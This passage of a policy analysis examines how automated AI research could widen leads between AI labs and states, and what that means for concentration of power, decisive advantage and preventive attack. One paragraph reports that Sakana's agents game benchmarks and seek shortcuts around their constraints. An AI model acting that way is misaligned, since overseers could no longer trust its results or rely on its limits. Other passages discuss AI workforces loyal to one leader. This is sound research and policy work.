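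The same equations give a rule for leads that Burtsev does not state. When one lab gets ahead, its own loop increases the lead, but its gains also help its rivals. Among equal labs, the lead's reproduction number is therefore a lab's own reproduction number minus the spillover.

| Three equal labs | Own loop | Gain from each rival | Number for the field | Number for a lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
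| Weak loops, secretive | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.55 | Improvements and leads both fade |
| Weak loops, open | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.35 | Field accelerates, leads fade |
| Strong loops, secretive | 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.05 | Field accelerates, leads grow |

Openness can speed up all labs and states while keeping them close together. Followers are in danger of falling behind when the leader's own automated research loop is strong enough to keep growing even after its advances leak.

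Burtsev also simulated three kinds of competition and measured how long each took to get from a capability level representing human-level AI to one representing superintelligence. Closed labs, with the leader's own number exactly at one, took 6.1 years and gradually drew apart. An open field took 2.8 years despite 20 percent less research effort. Competing national blocs put in 20 percent more effort than the baseline, but shared less and learned from one another more slowly, and took about 4.5 years. Burtsev chose all these settings for illustration, so the years mean little, but the comparison shows how a field with less effort can overtake one with more.

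### Whether small leads become decisive

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, gave the best-known argument that even a short lead can be decisive, meaning large enough to let its holder take over the world. Kokotajlo accepted a premise from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many competing projects. Kokotajlo thought a 30-year lead would have been enough during the Industrial Revolution, when, for example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

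Kokotajlo argued, against a common objection, that one project can pull ahead without out-researching the rest of the world. Every project can use the public discoveries, so the project with the most secret ones is always ahead, and it uses them to find more. Research would speed up much more than leaks would. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more, even if AI progress was gradual.

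Kokotajlo later withdrew the main argument because it confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader holds 60 ideas that nobody else has. If its nearest rival finds 120 ideas a year, the leader is six months ahead. If research speeds up tenfold, the same 60 ideas put it only 18 days ahead, and it would need 600 to stay six months ahead. It won't get that many if it makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses and the rest are public. The public discoveries speed up its rival too, so its lead in time shrinks quickly.

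The correction may go slightly too far. One reader asked whether power depends on the number of secret ideas rather than on time, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. In that case the 60 ideas give the leader the same power after the speedup as before, so faster progress alone doesn't make a small lead decisive. For that, the leader has to produce secret ideas faster than rivals can find or copy them. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing about 30 percent of the important research at the start could probably do this.

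Tom Davidson, who works on AI and growth, argued in 2025 that a country could become dominant through faster growth and economic scale alone, according to Sytsma. This requires only that the difference in growth rates last, not that the lead reinforce itself. For example, a country that produces a quarter of the world's output and grows 30 percent a year would overtake the rest of the world combined in under five years if everyone else grew 3 percent a year. In the one-line model, a λ of zero is enough, because φ then adds to the gap every year and nothing removes it.

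People who expect leads to erode think λ is well below zero. They can point to the routes by which methods and models already reach followers, and to the revenue a leader would lose by closing those routes.

The dispute is therefore about λ for the technology gap, specifically whether a leader's own research loop outweighs what spills over to rivals. The steady lag since 2023 doesn't settle this, because a gap that stays at 0.5 could come from a strong advantage that rivals erode quickly (φ = 0.5, λ = −1) or a weak one that they erode slowly (φ = 0.1, λ = −0.2). If automation adds 0.3 to λ, the gap in the first case rises from 0.5 to 0.7, about a twofold lead, and stops. In the second case, λ becomes +0.1 and the gap keeps growing indefinitely.

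Sudden jumps are more informative about λ than steady periods, because the extra gap that a jump opens fades at rate λ, whatever φ is. Half of that gap is gone in eight months if λ is −1, and in three and a half years if λ is −0.2. The jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 provides a test. If open models have recovered about half of the extra ground by the end of 2026, λ for that skill is near −1. If most of the gap is still there a year later, λ is much closer to zero, and a modest amount of automation could turn it positive.

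## Which companies and governments could adopt it, and how soon

Whether a leader pulls away depends partly on who else can automate AI research. The half-year lag in models isn't enough to determine that, because a group can rent a better agent than it can build, or own a million chips without having reorganized its laboratory. The table rates the main groups on money and organization, the two requirements in Horowitz's theory, and shows how the method will probably reach each one.

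| Group | Money and compute | Organizational readiness | Likeliest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | Very high: over a million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025 | High: agents already do much of the daily work | Their own models |
| US challengers (Meta, Amazon, SpaceXAI) | Very high: they own huge data centers | Medium: large staffs with other businesses to serve | Their own models, rented agents, hiring |
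| Chinese developers | Medium: plenty of new money, too few chips | High: young labs with practice at doing more with less | Their own models, published ideas, distillation |
| Start-ups built for the purpose | Low to medium: little compute next to a frontier developer | High: no old routines to undo | Rented and open-weight models |
| US government | High budget, but companies hold the models | Low: slow approval and strict security rules | Contracts with companies, legal pressure |
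| Chinese government | High: it could pool companies' chips | Low to medium: little public evidence | Direction of companies |
| Middle powers | Medium: Europe hosts 5 percent of AI computing infrastructure | Low to medium: talent and policy are scattered | Renting |
| Small and non-state groups | Low: a few chips | Varies: little to reorganize, few experts | Open-weight models and open research agents |

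Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and about a quarter of it in July. Based on the July figure, this section counts a group as having adopted automated AI research once agents lead a quarter of its own AI work, whatever the size of its models. Nobody has published dates for when other groups will reach that level, so the delays below are inferences. They are counted from July 2026, which means a six-month delay ends in January 2027.

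The ranges combine the time it takes to get agents and the time it takes to learn to delegate to them. A group that can rent the best public agents has them at once, while one that relies on models at the usual lag waits about six months. Learning to delegate takes three to five months. Anthropic took five, but newcomers start with better agents than Anthropic had in February. The shortest delays assume that a group learns while it waits, and the longest assume that it learns afterwards.

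| Group | Inferred delay | What sets the delay | Scale of research within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US developers | 0 to 3 months | Small differences in models and habits | Frontier |
| US challengers | 3 to 11 months | Learning time, plus the model lag if they use only their own agents | Frontier |
| Chinese developers | 6 to 15 months | Model lag and learning time, plus up to four months for scarce chips | Near the frontier, with fewer experiments |
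| Start-ups built for the purpose | 0 to 5 months | Learning time, which some have already served | Small and medium models |
| US government laboratories | 12 to 24 months | Approval, procurement and security | Frontier only through companies |
| Chinese government laboratories | 18 to 36 months | The same, after Chinese companies adopt | Near the frontier through companies |
| Middle powers | 3 to 12 months by renting, 2 years or more by building | Access to chips and a decision to spend | Small and medium models, unless they pool |
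| Small and non-state groups | 3 to 11 months | Learning time, plus the lag of open-weight models | Small models |

The allowances for chips, approval and procurement are guesses, so the government rows are the least reliable.

### The American leaders and their challengers

OpenAI and Google are probably no more than a few months behind Anthropic, but their published figures don't allow a direct comparison. Since July, OpenAI has scored its models on an index of their ability to help improve AI, with tasks that include debugging research systems, tuning training recipes, running experiments and helping to improve another model. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese guide to self-improving AI, reports scores of 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not released the full questions or the formula, so the score does not mean Sol can do 57.9 percent of the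 research. Google has disclosed only that long-running agents helped refine its next model.

OpenAI and Anthropic could realistically adopt a common measure of how much of each task their agents do alone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that OpenAI sorts its agents' success rates by the same list of tasks that Anthropic uses. But OpenAI does not publish this figure, and Anthropic publishes it only as a total. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended that the state require reporting of this kind.

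Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) have plenty of money and chips. Amazon's Ergo still trailed Moonshot's best model, but Amazon has less reason to hurry than the others because it earns money by renting data centers to Anthropic.

A challenger could move fastest by giving its researchers Claude or GPT-6 agents. But an American company, which could lose assets in an American court, may be more likely than an anonymous account holder abroad to obey the seller's ban on using its agents to build competitors. A challenger that uses only its own agents has to wait until they are good enough, so the range for challengers extends to 11 months.

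### The Chinese roadmap

On September 10, 2026, 35 Chinese researchers posted *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap for AI systems that direct their own improvement and build their successors. They include researchers at ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). Others work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026). Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes the paper as a study of how self-improvement could contain the rising cost of building advanced models.

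The authors divide self-improvement into five levels according to what the AI system gets to decide. They then sorted 491 existing papers by level.

| Level | What the AI system does | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | 75.4% (with Level 2) |
| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them | |
| 3 and 4 | Decides what the model learns next and how it adapts after release | 18.7% |
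| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself | 5.9% |

About 29 papers reached Level 5, but the level classifies their research designs. Nobody has yet shown gains that continue over several generations of models, and the paper that made the classification treats this as an open problem. People also keep a good deal of control at Level 5, since they can still set the objectives, protect the tests, decide what resources the system gets and veto a release.

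These levels differ from the Epoch AI scale Anthropic uses. Epoch's scale measures how much of a task an AI system does without help, while the Chinese levels are based on which decisions it makes. An agent that writes all the code for an upgrade designed by a person would be near the top of Epoch's scale but at Level 1 of the Chinese one. A company could therefore report a high share of automated work and a low level of self-improvement in the same month.

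The roadmap is the work of researchers, not a government plan. It shows that people at several of China's main AI institutions know the literature well and share a vocabulary for it, so a lack of ideas is unlikely to delay adoption there. The roadmap describes coding as the clearest route to self-improvement, because tests give immediate feedback on software changes. OpenAI and Anthropic have also had their earliest successes in coding.

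### What Chinese developers have done

Z.ai has given the most detailed account of automated research at a Chinese developer. On September 17, its founder, Tang Jie, announced that the company had got its GLM-5.3-Flash model running on Chinese-made chips in two weeks and raised its throughput 3.2-fold. 吕 (2026) reported in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* that agents driven by the larger GLM-5.3 did most of the work. The system runs on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. Their software lacked some basic components, and their documentation often left engineers guessing.

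According to ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), Tang found that agents usually got stuck because they didn't know why performance had fallen, and rarely because they couldn't write the code. A full test took hours and showed only that the system had become, say, 20 percent slower. So the engineers built small, quick checks that an agent could run at any time to see whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going and which option worked best under which conditions. With these, one agent traced a delay across two programming languages and cut the overhead of moving data between chips from over 30 percent to under 1 percent.

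That is organizational capital in Horowitz's sense, since the gain came from rebuilding the workplace around the agents. It also shows that a Chinese developer has independently learned the same lesson about reliable scores as Anthropic. But tuning a system that serves customers is among the easiest kinds of AI research to automate, because speed is simple to measure. Tang acknowledged that Z.ai was still far from recursive self-improvement, though he said "the smallest loop already exists". He also acknowledged that people still set the goals and reviewed every risky change.

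Z.ai also had investors to impress. It had raised 33.5 billion yuan the week before and assigned 60 percent of it, about 20 billion yuan (a little under $3 billion), to self-improvement. That is roughly eight times its annual rate of spending on R&D compute in 2025, but Anthropic spends as much on compute and infrastructure in about four weeks. Z.ai plans to train its next model in practice environments built by the current one, on data that its models generate and check. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), it wants that model to be "fully self-training".

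Other Chinese companies are working in the same direction. Kuaishou, a short-video company, lets agents propose changes, write the code and take part in live comparisons of old and new versions, according to Huxiu's guide. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese AI companies give jacquesthibs the impression that they take human-level AI seriously but have not yet accepted the idea of superintelligence. If so, they may automate research for ordinary commercial reasons, such as saving engineers' time, and invest less in the parts that would be useful only if recursive self-improvement became very strong.

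### Whether China thinks the gap is widening

On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua and Z.ai held a summit in Beijing where the heads of several Chinese AI programmes discussed the American lead. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Executives described American computing infrastructure as 10 to 100 times larger than China's. GDN Online quoted Lin as saying that "delivery alone likely consumes the majority of our computer infrastructure", which would leave little for research.

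Z.ai founder Tang Jie thought the gap between Chinese and American AI might be widening. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, his reason was that China releases many of its best models while the United States keeps many of its best ones private, so public comparisons make China look stronger than it is. This was surprising, since Z.ai had just listed its shares in Hong Kong and had reason to sound confident. But a founder who wants government help with chips also has reason to sound worried. METR later found that Anthropic's progress looked faster when its unreleased models were included, which supports his main point.

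By November the trade press had become pessimistic too. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation. The measured lag has fluctuated around six months, and nine months is well within its past range.

Money is becoming less of a problem for Chinese developers. DeepSeek has raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in its first outside funding, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, hopes to spend it within half a year, according to investor notes cited in Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). That would be about a third of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in the same time, and the gap was much larger in 2025. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion this year. Tencent and Alibaba together spent about 120 billion yuan on AI infrastructure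 in one quarter, roughly a tenth of the large American cloud companies' rate.

The Chinese labs DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot depend on investors, who could stop funding them. Their combined annual revenue is about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their money also buys fewer chips than it would in America. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that, by one American estimate, the United States has 74 percent of the world's computing power.

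Chinese labs make up part of the difference through efficiency. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, credits them with algorithms that relate the words in a long text using about a tenth of the computation. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, which measures how companies use AI, found that Chinese models handled about three-quarters of its customers' engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the American price. A lab whose agents cost a fifth as much can run five times as many on the same budget. But its experiments would cost as much as before, and the remaining quarter of tasks probably includes much of what AI research requires.

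China also has more labs that might adopt automated research. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with dozens of strong Chinese developers that take turns leading. If ten of these developers each had an independent 20 percent chance of adopting automated research within six months, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one would succeed. Their chances are not independent, because they all face the same chip shortage, and spreading scarce chips over dozens of companies makes it harder for any one to run large experiments. Still, a rival that watches only the two or three best-known Chinese labs could easily miss the first to adopt it.

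### Start-ups built to automate research

Some new laboratories exist solely to automate AI research. The AI researcher Richard Socher founded Recursive Superintelligence to automate coming up with research ideas, carrying them out and checking the results, according to Tokenfeed's *The AI that improves itself is no longer just a thought experiment*. Agents are worst at choosing ideas and checking results. A sceptic quoted in Der Spiegel (2026) objects that people still decide which code the AI should improve and have to check its work. A new company can at least choose its staff and tools with those weaknesses in mind.

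Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has a longer record. It has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement and argues in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* that the method can work on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets". Its main evidence comes from its own systems:

- In 2024, language models invented DiscoPOP, a method for training other models on human preferences.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps a family of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It more than doubled its starting score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, for a gain of 30 percentage points.
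- ShinkaEvolve (2025) evolves programs and needed only 150 attempts to solve hard optimisation problems.
- The AI Scientist generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. *Nature* published the work in March 2026.

Sakana's results show that a modest laboratory can automate a good deal of research, but they are weaker evidence that it can reach the frontier. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting score must have been below 30 percent, which left a lot of room for improvement, and rewriting an agent's code does not change the underlying model. DiscoPOP did change how models learn, but testing whether such a method works at large scale takes the compute that Sakana wants to do without. If experiments near frontier size are unnecessary, Sakana's approach could work for every country with good researchers and few chips.

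Sakana has also found that its agents learn to pass benchmarks with changes that fail in real use, and that they look for shortcuts around their constraints. It promises to publish openly, including negative results. The negative results may help other small laboratories more than a successful system would, because leading laboratories usually don't share records of their failed experiments.

Small teams can't yet claim recursive self-improvement. Huxiu's guide describes AIDE², a research agent that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. These versions also did better on unseen tasks and cheated less on their tests. But nobody showed that later versions were better at making the next improvement, which recursive self-improvement requires.

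### How governments adopt through companies

Companies own the frontier models, so a government that wants to use them has to buy access or compel the companies to provide it. The US government has tried both this year, and it has also decided who else may use the models.

An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that these events amount to licensing in practice.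 In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Officials can use early access to learn what a model can do, but 30 days is too short to reorganize a laboratory around it. The government's power to withdraw a model is more useful for controlling adoption by others. Anyone doing AI research with Fable 5 lost it for 19 days, about a tenth of the usual six-month lag. A brief withdrawal therefore does little to slow a follower, but a lasting one could add months. A ban on sales doesn't by itself prevent a developer's own researchers from using the model, so a long ban could widen the gap between the company and its customers.

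The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that money and legal power don't always get a government the model it wants. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any such restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

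The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every developer that updates its models has that ability. If officials applied the argument generally, they would want models they control, and the military would end up with older copies on closed networks while companies moved ahead. Buying from a more willing company avoids the conflict but makes the military dependent on that company's research progress. This is one reason the table gives government laboratories a delay of one to two years even though the leading developers are American.

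The Chinese government has similar choices. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, is moving up the government's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley. If the government wanted AI mainly for factories and public services, it would have little reason to pool its companies' chips in one project. If it changed its mind, it could pool them faster than an American government could, and Chinese developers might then adopt automated AI research sooner than the range given for them suggests.

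Chinese officials also control access to chips and models. In January, eWeek reported that Beijing had urged some companies to pause purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips and use domestic ones, even though Washington had approved the sales. This may build a domestic chip industry but slow research now. Popa (2026) reported in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that by July Beijing was weighing limits on foreign access to China's best open models. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, argued against such limits and said that security comes from openness.

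Governments may also consider stealing the method. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal artificial general intelligence if China gets it first, and rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing it. Such planning makes sense only if a government expects the technology to spread too slowly on its own.

### Middle powers: building, renting or pooling

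Countries outside the two leading ones can build their own frontier developer, rent someone else's models or pool resources with other countries. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which draws on about 300 publications, puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and finds that Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. EU start-ups attract a small share of global AI funding, little of the top talent works in Europe, and electricity costs much more than in the United States.

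Any large European country could afford to build models as a follower, since it could match what Z.ai spent on R&D compute in 2025. Competing with the leaders costs far more. European developers have an advantage over Chinese ones because they can buy or rent the best American chips. Yet they lag the leaders by a similar amount, which suggests that a lack of money, staff and ambition has held them back more than access to hardware has.

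**Renting** AI agents is by far the fastest way to adopt automated research. A national laboratory could give its researchers American agents this month and learn to delegate work to them by spring. The UK's AI Security Institute already delegates some of its research to AI systems, although it trains no frontier models. But a renter depends on the seller and the seller's government. In June, customers lost access to Anthropic's best models overnight because of a US government decision. Open-weight models are a natural backup, but they are about six months behind the best models, and most of the good ones come from China, which may restrict them.

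Countries could do more useful research by pooling their agents and chips. Under a simple formula in which research depends equally on labour and compute, five national programmes that each have a tenth of a leader's agents and chips would together do half the leader's research, whether or not they merged. If they stayed separate, however, they would duplicate much of that work. A merged programme could also test ideas on models too large for any one country. Fragmented policy is the main obstacle. Negele and colleagues find that EU and national responses do not match the scale of the possible disruption.

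Their main recommendation is that the President of the European Commission commission a report on preparedness, modelled on the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which took about a year. At the pace of change at Anthropic this year, a report that took as long would be out of date when it appeared. Governments could start renting agents and negotiating shared computing capacity while the report was being written.

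The best mix of approaches varies by country. Japan has Sakana, deep scientific talent and a national strategy for computing infrastructure, so it can test whether small-scale self-improvement works. Britain has a government institute whose staff know the frontier models well. France can work through the EU or, probably faster, with a few partners. The Gulf states have money and energy but few researchers, and they need American permission to import the best chips. They are better placed to host other people's data centers, perhaps in return for guaranteed access to the models that run there.

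Negele and colleagues warn that Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation. Renting foreign models leads toward dependence, but a country that waits until it has built its own developer risks falling behind. Renting first makes sense if the country keeps its own records, tests and trained staff, which it could use with another model if it lost access.

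### Small and non-state groups

Small groups can adopt the method almost as fast as anyone. Nine core contributors to *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and web research, rated how independently AI agents worked on 11 kinds of task in building it. On a five-level scale, the tasks came out between Level 2 and Level 4 overall. At Level 4, agents do the work alone within objectives that people set. Only one of the 99 ratings was Level 5, where the AI would also choose the research objectives. The ratings are the builders' own impressions, and the scale is not Anthropic's, but they describe much the same division of labour.

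A group with one chip could run Karpathy's autoresearch program today, but it could not test the program's discoveries on large models. Small groups are therefore likely to adopt automated AI research widely without getting closer to the frontier.

Criminal and terrorist groups have less reason to try. Attackers of every kind took up hacking with AI agents within ten months, because hacking brings them money or information directly. They could get most of what AI research would bring them sooner by renting a capable model under a false name or downloading one for free. The more likely exceptions are groups that want to change a model, for instance by removing its safeguards, which takes far less research than building a better one.

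## What the pattern of spread means for the concentration of power

Most followers will automate their research months or years after the leaders, and few will do it at frontier scale. The delay gives the leaders some power over everyone behind them, and the amount depends on three gaps: between the models a company uses internally and those it sells, between companies, and between states. A policy that narrows one gap can widen another.

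### Inside a company, between companies and between states

Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model about three and a half months before ordinary customers did. If capability grows fourfold a year, that head start makes the internal model 1.5 times as capable as the public one. If capability grows 16-fold a year, it makes the internal model 2.2 times as capable.

Slow spread to rivals lets a company lengthen this head start. If no competitor sells anything close to its best model, the company can keep that model for its own research and sell an older one without losing many customers. After a year of holding back, its internal model would be four times as capable as the public one at the slower growth rate and 16 times as capable at the faster rate. Fast spread keeps the head start short, because a company that holds back its best model loses customers to rivals.

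Fist and colleagues worry that this gap could give one company great economic power, or an advantage in hacking or persuasion. They admit the risk is speculative but point to what companies have done before. In the seventeenth century the Dutch East India Company won a world monopoly on nutmeg by killing, enslaving or expelling most of the people of the Banda Islands. In the 1950s the United Fruit Company used lobbying and public relations to bring about a coup in Guatemala. Both companies had state support, since the Dutch company held a government charter and the CIA carried out the coup. A company with a secret model may likewise be most dangerous when its government shares the benefits.

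If automated AI research spreads slowly between companies, the leader can use the revenue from its better models to buy more chips and do more research, while its rivals lose customers. If it spreads quickly, rivals match each model before it has earned much. Companies still do not become equal, because once they all know the same methods, chips largely determine who does the most research. Fast spread would probably leave a few chip-rich companies competing with one another. The industry would still be concentrated, but customers and governments would have a choice of supplier.

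When automated AI research spreads slowly between states, the followers' companies, laboratories and armed forces work with weaker models. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers what happens if the most important abilities need far more compute than anyone has yet spent. Only the United States and perhaps China could then reach them, and other countries could face "military irrelevancy" without some international agreement. The paper proposes measuring a country's position by how much model output of a given quality it can sustain, and by how quickly it could redirect its computing to a national purpose in an emergency. A country with many scattered data centers might do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

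American chip controls slow the spread of AI to China but let American companies keep learning from one another, so they widen the gap between the two countries without necessarily widening the gap between American companies. If China responded by pooling its companies' chips in one project, it would narrow the gap with the United States but concentrate power within China.

### How a short lead could become decisive

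Besides the economic feedback in RAND's model, a lead in AI research could become a lead in military science. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made progress that would have taken a century at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which are meant to carry nuclear missiles undetected. Before the last of them entered service, undersea sensing would be fifty years ahead of where it had been expected to be when the submarines retire. At that speed, a rival six months behind would lack advances that would have taken five years at the old pace.

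Such a lead could be hard to counter for several reasons. Frontier models have tended to improve in mathematics, coding and writing together, so the first developer to reach one important threshold may be the first to reach many. Rivals may see little of the research if it happens inside a data center. AI could also plan further ahead than an opponent. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps in which a move looks good until many steps later. A commander who can't see that far ahead will fall into them, so a modest advantage in planning depth could suddenly become a large advantage on the battlefield.

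Power could also become concentrated within a country. Tom Davidson and two colleagues warn that a head of state or company leader might secretly build an AI workforce that is loyal to one person. Today, a leader who wants to seize power needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some will refuse. AI agents would remove much of that check, and if the technology spread slowly, other institutions would lack comparable agents to resist the leader.

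### Why the advantage may be smaller than it looks

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects conflicting views on how much the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain. RAND published it with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence. A leading state could safely invade a nuclear-armed rival only if it could destroy all the rival's weapons first or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at the same time, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender has cheaper options, such as decoys or missile submarines in an inland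 lake. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a similar case about conventional war. Commanders avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Superhuman speed would help more, but each success makes the new weapon the enemy's main target. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jammers and nets. A military that relied on AI would have to replace equipment constantly, and its factory output would limit its gains. Even a decisive victory might not achieve its political aim. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

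Armed forces also take time to absorb new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an unprepared military to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. CNAS adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence, which may sometimes be unworkable. In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach milestones so close together that none could exploit a lead, and they think the leader would be unsure how long its lead would last.

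I find these arguments convincing on the conquest of nuclear-armed states but weaker elsewhere. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a deterrent does not stop a company or government from dominating people in its own country. Half-year lags support Vaynman and Volpe's argument, but the same lag gives the leader a larger advantage when research is faster. The two armies fighting in Ukraine have broadly similar technology, so the war may not show how well an army adapts to a much more capable opponent. Weisiger accepts that hacking is where AGI could most plausibly outperform people, but expects physical isolation from the internet to protect critical systems. Isolation helps, but Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, got into an isolated plant, probably on USB drives.

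### What those left behind can do

Countries that fall behind have the same basic options as states that failed to adopt earlier military innovations.

A country can ally with a leader in AI, trading land, energy or political support for access to its models. This option takes the fewest resources, and most middle powers will probably choose it despite the dependence it brings.

A weaker state can also counter the leader without matching it. Fearon's hidden submarines are one example. MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) quotes RAND's advice that the US military use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception and cyber resilience. Weaker states can use at least the last two. Another RAND report, on resilience as a national advantage, argues that success will depend less on how countries develop models than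 on how they deploy them. Karl Mueller, writing in the RAND collection, suggests that China could let Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what it needs, and put the technology to better use. Attacking American laboratories would defeat that strategy.

The most dangerous choice is preventive attack, which means fighting now because waiting looks worse. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination against data centers, chip factories, power supplies or researchers. The leader might also attack to keep its advantage. Burdette and Demelash consider both motives in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

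### Why abrupt gains are more dangerous

Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, a weaker state loses by attacking and can tolerate the consequences of waiting. If AI improves abruptly and soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may leave the weaker state worse off than a war would.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose an attack prevents the leader from dominating half of the time. Attacking is worth it for the weaker state if

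chance of domination × 0.5 × loss from domination > cost of attacking

The numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | Chance of domination | Loss | Expected benefit of attacking | Cost | Worth attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains, open attack | 10% | 100 | 5 | 40 | No |
| Abrupt gains, open attack | 90% | 100 | 45 | 40 | Yes |
| Abrupt gains, but nuclear weapons halve the loss | 90% | 50 | 22.5 | 40 | No |
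| Gradual gains, covert sabotage | 10% | 100 | 5 | 4 | Yes |

The third row illustrates Fearon's argument with numbers. The fourth shows why small, deniable attacks are harder to prevent than wars, even when AI progress is gradual. Gradual progress also lets a state wait and attack later if its fears come true, an option the calculation leaves out. When spread is fast, a follower has less to fear because it will have similar models in a few months and is less likely to be dominated. The worst combination is therefore abrupt progress and slow spread.

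Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily capable in some narrow areas. This description seems closest to what has happened so far. Epoch AI's overall index has risen steadily, but AISI saw hacking ability jump in April 2026.

Leaders act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' views on first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered responses that could destabilise relations with China. Mueller advises leading countries not to oversell AGI's military potential, but companies that need investors have a strong incentive to oversell it.

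### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring states from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A state that built it and kept control could gain power over the others, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding, first by covertly degrading its training runs and, if necessary, by destroying data centers. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

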